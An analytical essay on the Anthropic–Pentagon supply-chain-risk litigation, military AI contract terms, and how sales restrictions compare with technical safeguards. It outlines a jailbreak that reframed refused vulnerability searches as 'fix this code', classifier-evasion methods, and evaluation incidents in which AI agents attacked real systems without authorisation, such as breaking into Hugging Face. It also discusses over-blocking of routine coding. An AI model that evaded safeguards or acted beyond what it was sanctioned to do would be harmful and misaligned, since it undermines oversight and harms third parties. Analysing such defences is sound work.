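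Lin held that the statute's terms "adversary" and "subvert" refer to covert acts such as planting malicious code, not to a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. The government argued that Anthropic's hostility in the press suggested it might turn to sabotage later, but Lin found nothing to support that inference. The department had originally argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. It backed away from this claim after Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and that cloud providers and the department test each new model before using it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

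Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The statute allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and it requires the secretary to tell Congress which ones he considered. His six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss any such measures.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum said the risk rose as the company became more hostile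 "through the press". The government argued that it would have judged a silent refusal equally risky. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a risk.

On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin took this as a sign that the department did not really fear sabotage, which seems right. But the email also suggests that the department cared a good deal about the contract term itself, which was the government's explanation for its actions.

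#### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit adopted that explanation. In April, its three judges had refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* stresses that they did not decide at that stage whether the designation was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

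In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Its key word is "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that, under the majority's reading of the statute, a developer manipulates a model's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

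The two readings of the statutes can therefore both stand, but the constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile because the courts were looking at the same events. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. Lin had found that the public criticism prompted the punishment. She had also held that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the designation, while the majority considered prompt notice and a chance to contest it afterwards sufficient. The department had also failed to follow the advance-notice procedure in section 4713, but the majority treated this as harmless.

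The majority asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. This test requires much less evidence than proving an actual danger would. One of the main examples of Claude refusing a government user came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The example is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

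Every large developer does both. If training a model to refuse some requests is manipulation, the statute could apply to OpenAI and Google as easily as to Anthropic, and only the secretary's judgement of what national security requires would protect them. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have avoided this result by reading a requirement of malicious intent into section 4713 too.

#### The request for a rehearing

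Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full court (*en banc*). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's objection that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A week later, Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

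On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a full-court rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that lets a department exclude a supplier for how it trains its product. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

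#### What contractors may do meanwhile

The surviving designation covers work for the Department of War and does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. For example, a company that sells route-planning software to the army and to supermarkets may keep using Claude for the supermarkets. For the army version, according to Mondaq, the ban can cover Claude both as part of the product and as a tool for performing the contract, but only after a contracting officer has written it into that contract.

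This is stricter in one respect than the designation that Lin struck down. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that the Justice Department had told her court a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. However, Steptoe pointed out on 19 October that the Department of War had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, although it had been asking contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. A cautious company may well drop Claude from both versions of its software, since keeping them separate and proving it costs money.

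### The terms other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. It later published parts of the contract, which allows use "for all lawful purposes" and then lists limits.

One limit bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit therefore depends on the government's own rules. The department's policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. That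 would be a real protection if a court agreed with OpenAI's reading.

OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause a few days after the announcement, following public criticism. The revised text says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and expressly covers personal data bought from brokers. This wording comes close to what Anthropic wanted, but "intentionally" leaves a gap because agencies that monitor foreigners also collect Americans' messages unintentionally. The clause is also tied to existing law, which the two sides may interpret differently.

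Google's terms are known mainly from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no power to veto lawful operations. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Stating that a product is not intended for a use is weaker than banning that use, and Google can't rely on its filters to enforce a ban if it has agreed to help change them on request.

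xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems in February, before Anthropic's deadline. Press reports of that deal mention no exceptions like OpenAI's.

| Company | Basic standard | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused deal) | Most restrictions dropped | Prohibited | Mass surveillance prohibited |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited |
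| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | "Not intended" without appropriate oversight | Mass surveillance "not intended" |
| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | No special limit reported | No special limit reported |

#### Checking the terms on classified systems

A written ban does little if nobody can tell when the customer breaks it. On classified networks, outsiders cannot see the prompts or even the list of projects. Anthropic's red lines were stricter than its rivals', but it was no better able to detect violations, because it couldn't see how the department used Claude either.

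OpenAI claims a practical advantage because it runs its models from the cloud instead of handing them over, keeps its own safety systems in place, and involves staff with security clearances. A classifier could block some forbidden requests, and a cleared engineer might notice a pattern of misuse. But a request to match two lists of names looks the same whether the people on them are foreign soldiers or American protesters, unless the text identifies them. An engineer who noticed misuse could not tell the public, but could go to an inspector general or a congressional committee, and OpenAI could end the contract. In an internal memo quoted in Judge Lin's order, Amodei dismissed the arrangement's safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, and his judgement seems too harsh for a system that can at least refuse obvious violations.

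The more effectively OpenAI's safeguards block military requests, the more they resemble the restrictions that the appeals court called manipulation. A purely contractual limit blocks no requests, so it is safer for the supplier but easier for the customer to ignore. A company that wanted its limits checked without having the power to block requests itself could ask for audits by security-cleared inspectors who report to Congress, but none of the published terms include such audits.

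### What the refusal changed

The department replaced Anthropic, but slowly. In May it announced agreements for its classified networks with suppliers including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that draws on CNBC's reporting, the military had meanwhile used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, even after the talks collapsed. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it was not using it for "war activities".

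Demand for Anthropic's products grew elsewhere in the government. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, was reportedly deploying the company's Mythos model for cybersecurity. Michael explained this by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws. But the department would not trust Anthropic's newest model with sensitive networks if it were very afraid of sabotage.

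In his November remarks, Michael also objected that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Both bans appear in the company's published policy. But Anthropic had offered in the negotiations to drop every restriction except its two red lines, so the deal Hegseth turned down would apparently have removed both bans.

The department could therefore get almost everything Anthropic refused to provide from other suppliers, though replacing Claude may have delayed some projects. As far as outsiders can tell, the refusal did keep Anthropic out of the two uses it had objected to. It also made the terms of military AI contracts a matter of public debate. OpenAI might well have published and revised less if people had not compared its agreement line by line with the one Anthropic turned down.

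Anthropic's costs are harder to establish because most of the figures come from the company itself. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even two billion would be ten times the most that the 2025 agreement could have paid, so the lost contract was a small part of the punishment. Lin's injunction stopped much of the rest.

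Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, but also that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors evidently did not expect the exclusion to ruin it. A smaller company that earned most of its money from defence work could not have kept refusing for nine months and would probably have signed before the deadline.

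That difference affects what other suppliers will do. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had seen contracts terminated and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Hegseth's memorandum still requires the any-lawful-use clause in the department's AI contracts, and the appeals court has confirmed that he may exclude a supplier for refusing an essential term. A developer that objects to a military use now has good reason to raise it before signing the first contract, when it can still walk away as IBM did, rather than after the customer depends on its product.

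## Sales restrictions compared with technical safeguards

A developer can try to keep dangerous people from using its models, or try to make the models less useful to those who gain access. Most developers do some of both. The effect of each measure depends on how many misusers it stops and whether they can get the same help elsewhere.

### An illustrative calculation

Let *c* be the share of would-be misusers whom a customer restriction covers, *b* the share of covered misusers it stops, and *s* the share of stopped misusers who find an equal substitute. If every misuser would do the same amount of harm, the restriction prevents *c* × *b* × (1 − *s*) of the total harm.

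To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a restriction covers 80 per cent of misusers and stops half of those it covers, or 40 per cent of all misusers. If 70 per cent of the misusers it stops find an equal substitute, the restriction prevents 12 per cent of the harm. If only 10 per cent do, it prevents 36 per cent.

A technical safeguard that stopped 90 per cent of all misusers would prevent 27 or 81 per cent of the harm, given the same two rates of substitution. If the two measures worked independently, 6 per cent of misusers would get past both (0.6 × 0.1), so together they would stop 94 per cent.

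| Harm prevented | 70% find a substitute | 10% find a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction alone | 12% | 36% |
| Safeguard alone | 27% | 81% |
| Both, if independent | 28% | 85% |
| A perfect measure | 30% | 90% |

Sales restrictions and technical safeguards both prevent less harm when the misusers they stop can switch to another developer's model. If this substitution rate is 70 per cent, improving a safeguard from 90 to 99 per cent effectiveness prevents less than an additional 3 per cent of the total harm. Halving the rate to 35 per cent would more than double the harm either measure prevents, but a single company can rarely do that, because the rate depends mostly on what other developers sell or publish.

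In the table, adding a customer restriction to a good safeguard gains only one to four percentage points, but this assumes that the two measures work independently. The true gain could be smaller or larger. Some attackers can get past both measures, such as a state hacking group with the resources to invent companies and develop jailbreaks. If the restriction stops only amateurs whom the safeguard would have stopped anyway, it adds nothing. But it might mainly stop people whom the safeguard misses, such as distillers, whose requests look ordinary.

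Restrictions can also make a safeguard more effective by limiting how many times an attacker can try. Stopping 90 per cent of attempts is much easier than stopping 90 per cent of attackers, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, about 65 per cent of attackers succeed within ten tries. If the company closes an account after three tries and identity checks prevent the attacker from opening another, about 27 per cent succeed.

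The formula leaves out the burden on honest customers. It also treats substitutes as either equally good or useless, although many refused customers would find one that is slightly worse.

### The Fable 5 bypass

The Fable 5 case is a good test of the formula because the government restricted access to the model over a weakness in its safeguards, and Anthropic then strengthened the safeguards to get the restriction lifted.

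#### How the safety margin works

In its post on Fable's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. *Prohibited uses*, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems, help attackers far more than defenders. *High-risk dual uses*, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are normal work for security professionals, but Anthropic blocks them until it can better ensure that only people it trusts have access. *Low-risk dual uses* include finding flaws that other available models or tools can already find. *Benign uses* include debugging and fixing known flaws. Anthropic also blocks much of the low-risk group and some benign work as a safety margin, even though these requests are probably harmless.

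A safety margin in a classifier's blocking threshold limits what an attacker can gain from a jailbreak. Suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger. A plain request for an exploit scores 80, and a plain request to look for flaws scores 45. A jailbreak disguises a request and lowers its score by 20 points. If the developer blocks everything above 70, the disguised exploit request scores 60 and gets through. Blocking everything above 40 stops that request. The disguised request to look for flaws still gets through with a score of 25, but it gives the attacker little of value. The lower threshold also blocks every honest programmer's request that scores between 40 and 70.

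#### What Amazon's researchers elicited

Anthropic showed the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for reporting security flaws. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test whether a repair works.

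Anthropic adds that Fable identified a number of vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. That is a little more than Moussouris's summary suggests. A script that checks a repair may have to attempt the attack, so an intruder can use the same code as a starting point.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the method. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic disputed the suggestion.

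#### Whether weaker models were substitutes

Anthropic tested the report's findings on other models. It says several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

If that is right, almost anyone refused this kind of help from Fable could get it elsewhere. With a substitution rate of 95 per cent, even a perfect measure would prevent only 5 per cent of the harm. The government's order and Anthropic's later fix would therefore both have achieved very little against this behaviour.

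Outside experts partly support Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* covers an open letter in which dozens of security specialists said that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the reported results. However, most of them had not read the paper, and Moussouris had received it from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the bypass easy to carry out but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

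The bigger gap in the evidence is that the weaker models reproduced findings about known and planted flaws. This kind of test cannot show whether the same bypass would have let Fable find flaws that no other model could. Finding out would require running the technique on code with flaws that weaker models had already missed, and the published accounts do not describe such a test. Anthropic may well be right that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but this is the claim an outsider would most want to check.

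Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that uses the same reasoning. Ratings run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new rates 0 regardless of the other three factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have rated highly, but one that helped someone find it today would rate 0, because every scanner detects it.

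This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it gives a developer a reason to describe its rivals' models as equally capable whenever someone jailbreaks its own. Someone other than the developer should therefore measure the first criterion.

#### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9 per cent, which would mean a tenth as many failures as a rate of 99 per cent. Both figures cover only that technique and are little evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

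The change also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Fable was already cautious. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards had switched users to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average includes people who never write code, so programmers probably saw the switch more often. After the relaunch, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the bugs remain.

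Anthropic loosened the rules two months later. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new version is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not to write exploits for them. Partly for that reason, users of its coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session. Anthropic made a similar correction in biology, where it had blocked almost all questions when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

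The public can now use Fable for much of the work that previously required the bypass. Either the behaviour was never very dangerous, as Anthropic maintained, or other models had caught up enough that blocking it was pointless. A wide safety margin makes most sense temporarily, while a capability is new and the developer is still working out which requests are harmful.

### What outsiders have tested

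Most of the favourable figures on safeguards come from the companies that built them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic describe the company's defence against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The earlier system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. Attackers got around it by scattering a forbidden question through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. The new system reads the prompt and answer together. A first check, which uses signals from inside the model and takes very little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second check that takes more compute.

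The team found that this system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, down from 0.38 per cent for the earlier version. In over 1,700 hours of paid attacks, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. But experts working outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found methods that worked on most questions against an intermediate version.

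An attacker who gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak may also end up with a much less capable model. In the same research, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 per cent with one method of disguise and 49 per cent with another. The researchers warn that somebody could develop a method that does less damage.

These results probably won't apply to cybersecurity. Very few honest people need detailed help with nerve agents, but programmers look for flaws in their own code every day, so a cybersecurity classifier could wrongly flag far more innocent requests.

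Outside testing is less reassuring. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), who works at a public Italian research institute, used open-weight AI models to attack three Anthropic models. Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. In the tests run on all three models, attacks succeeded in 2.72 per cent of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76 per cent against the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19 per cent against the newer Fable 5.1.

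The increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be partly due to the newer model Franco used to attack Fable 5.1. The requests also covered subjects such as misinformation and hate speech, for which Anthropic's cyber and biology classifiers were not designed. Both Fable versions almost never complied with requests to write exploits and ransomware, which is some independent evidence that the safeguards work where Anthropic concentrated its effort. When Fable 5 blocked a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and it was less capable but easier to jailbreak on those subjects.

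UKTN (2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though finding a broad jailbreak took about 40 times as long as before, up from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes the improvement to targeted investment rather than smarter models. A company that cuts this spending should therefore expect its next model to be less secure.

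Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is outside the company, but the public has only Anthropic's account of its judgement, not the test results. Anthropic also says that CAISI and the British institute had earlier tested several versions of its classifiers, and that their findings helped the company strengthen them.

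### Which measure suits which threat

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *misuse*, in which the user is the adversary, from *misalignment*, in which the AI system is the adversary. Even within misuse, the balance between sales restrictions and technical safeguards depends on who the user is.

**An anonymous criminal** usually lives in a supported country and pays with a working card, possibly someone else's. Rules on location and ownership don't cover this person, so *c* is close to zero. Technical safeguards provide most of the protection, at least for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do. Vetting helps indirectly, by letting the developer keep strict safeguards for everyone it knows nothing about. Neither measure prevents much romance scamming or other simple fraud, because the criminal has many substitutes.

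**A verified customer with a harmful purpose** faces classifiers that the company has deliberately loosened. The remaining protections are the blocks that apply at every tier, such as the one on ransomware, along with logs, contract terms and the customer's fear of exposure. For work like the chikungunya project, a review of the research itself would probably be a better safeguard than an improved classifier.

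**A state agency** may belong to a foreign adversary or to the developer's own government. The ownership rule formally covers an adversary's agency, but the agency can set up front companies, steal keys and wait. Safeguards at least force it to put effort into getting each restricted answer. A friendly government can negotiate for weaker filters, and the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic suggests that an American supplier takes a legal risk by training a model to refuse. If the agency controls both the technical settings and what is kept secret about them, the developer's most dependable choice is whether to sell at all. Refusing to sell mostly just keeps the developer out of the work, since the agency can buy from another supplier.

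A rival that copies a model by training on its outputs sends requests that are harmless one by one, so a classifier that looks for dangerous content won't catch them. The useful defences are detecting coordinated accounts, checking identities and hiding the model's reasoning. Customer restrictions make the most sense for this threat because the danger lies in who the customer is, but the published evasion figures are also worst for it. Still, a rival that needs fresh outputs from the best model has few equally good alternatives, so closing one of its accounts may achieve more than closing a scammer's.

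A model can act without authorisation even when no customer is involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI was running the models itself and no customer had asked for the attack, so even perfect country restrictions and identity checks would not have prevented it.

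In a similar incident, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models and found that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions the institute recorded, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol was running without its cyber classifiers, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design. Testers often remove such protections to measure what a model can do, so the safeguards that developers build against misuse by customers may be missing when a model misbehaves in a laboratory. The relevant defences there are a sealed test network, tight limits on passwords and permissions, and monitoring that can stop an agent partway through a task. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend treating a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider.

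Sales policy can affect this threat slightly, for example if a developer lets only customers with good monitoring run its most autonomous agents. But customer restrictions mainly determine who can use a company's models, so they are not evidence that the models are under control.

### Evidence from banking and export controls

AI companies' customer checks are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on crime. Banks and exporters have run comparable checks for decades, and researchers have tried to measure the results.

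The most direct test of identity checks is an experiment in *Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up untraceable companies, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify their customers. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent did not ask for any.

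If AI companies' checks failed that often, *b* would be about one half, the figure in the illustrative calculation. The companies may do better, because two or three developers with a lot to lose can apply a rule more consistently than thousands of small firms can.

Anti-money-laundering rules look less effective when researchers measure their effect on crime rather than compliance with procedures. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent, and probably about 0.2 per cent, of the criminal money moving through the financial system. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) calculated that banks and other businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as authorities recover from criminals.

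Both figures measure only seizures, so they don't count crimes that people abandoned because laundering the proceeds was too difficult, or cases that the police solved using bank records. Still, they suggest that a large and expensive system of checks can coexist with a large amount of the activity it is meant to stop.

Banking is also an unusually hard case because a launderer turned away by one bank can try thousands of others, or use cash, property or cryptocurrency. Only a handful of companies sell the most capable AI models, so a customer refused a new model may have no equivalent alternative for a few months after its release. But AI companies are worse placed in another respect. Banks must report suspicious customers to the authorities, who can prosecute them, whereas an AI company often does nothing beyond refusing the applicant.

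Export controls have raised the price of goods more reliably than they have cut off supply. The KSE Institute, a think tank in Kyiv, estimated that Russia's imports of goods needed on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their level before the full-scale invasion, despite sanctions by most of the countries that make the key components. A study by Bank of Finland researchers found that the prices Chinese sellers charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for the same goods sold elsewhere.

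Grunewald and Fist (2025) of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because little is known about evasion, even for physical goods that have to cross a border. Customs officers can't inspect access to a hosted model, but its seller can immediately cut off anyone it catches evading its restrictions, which a chip maker can't do.

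A higher price deters some misusers more than others. A restriction that nearly doubles the cost of using a model might end a small fraud operation, since its profits depend on cheap labour, but an army or a rival developer would pay the extra cost.

Controls can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export rules, added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate them, writes that the wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. It took years to win exemptions for defensive work. She considers the June order a repeat of that mistake, and argued in a July post that losing Fable and Mythos had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down. The models were offline for less than three weeks, which is far too short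 to show an effect either way.

### The incentive objection

A customer restriction costs the company that adopts it money, and the company can drop it at any time. Sceptics conclude that such rules will last only while they cost little. The reversals on military work at OpenAI, Meta and Google support this view, since each company loosened its rule when it excluded a valuable group of customers.

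Some restrictions, though, are good for business, such as bans on using a model's outputs to train a competitor, and we should expect companies to keep those. The objection is strongest for rules that turn away paying customers without benefiting the company.

Commercial pressure also affects technical safeguards. False alarms annoy customers, and running classifiers takes computing power. Anthropic narrowed Fable's margin partly in response to complaints from users. It said the classifiers had become more precise, which would be a real improvement, but a company under commercial pressure could say the same after only lowering its standards. Outsiders would find a small change in a classifier's threshold harder to notice than a line deleted from a usage policy.

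#### Public commitments

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in the safety frameworks they assessed had become weaker over time without a clear justification, so the embarrassment of going back on a public promise may not be enough to prevent it. Companies rarely publish a log of changes with reasons, so a reader can't easily tell whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because it gave in to pressure. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to what competitors are doing. If each company may relax its standards once another has, all of them could end up with weak standards without anyone breaking a promise.

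The same assessment gives some grounds for optimism. A company that adopted all the best practices already found among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. Stronger promises are evidently possible, because at least one company has already made each of them.

#### Audits

Besides reviewing a sample of bans, an auditor could check whether a classifier's threshold changed after a sales meeting or whether refused applicants gained access through another department. Few companies have the internal structure for this. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had an executive dedicated to risk. The median score was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Anthropic also says it commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards before release. That is useful, but a company that chooses its testers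 and summarises their findings keeps most of the control. An audit would answer the objection better if the auditor could publish without the company's permission.

#### Law

Laws can make it expensive for companies to break their promises. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A single fine of that size would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to keep a restriction like Anthropic's ownership rule, which reportedly cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

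The European Union's penalties are larger. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most capable models, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires them to give the EU's AI Office their risk frameworks, and lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, alongside filtering inputs and outputs.

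A developer that has told the AI Office it relies on vetting to control a serious risk can't quietly stop vetting, because it would have to show that something else now controls the risk. That answers much of the objection for the gravest dangers. However, the code is voluntary and Meta declined to sign it, although the duties in the Act still apply. The extra duties also cover only large-scale risks from the most capable models, so they would not oblige a company to keep a ban on campaign letters or to keep refusing a police contract.

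Law has another advantage over a company's own promise: it also binds the company's competitors. If every supplier in a large market has to apply the same check, a refused customer has fewer places to go and the honest company loses less business. That lowers *s*, which a single company can't do by improving its own vetting. But the law only affects suppliers within its reach, and a customer who can download the weights of a model nearly as good will still have a substitute.
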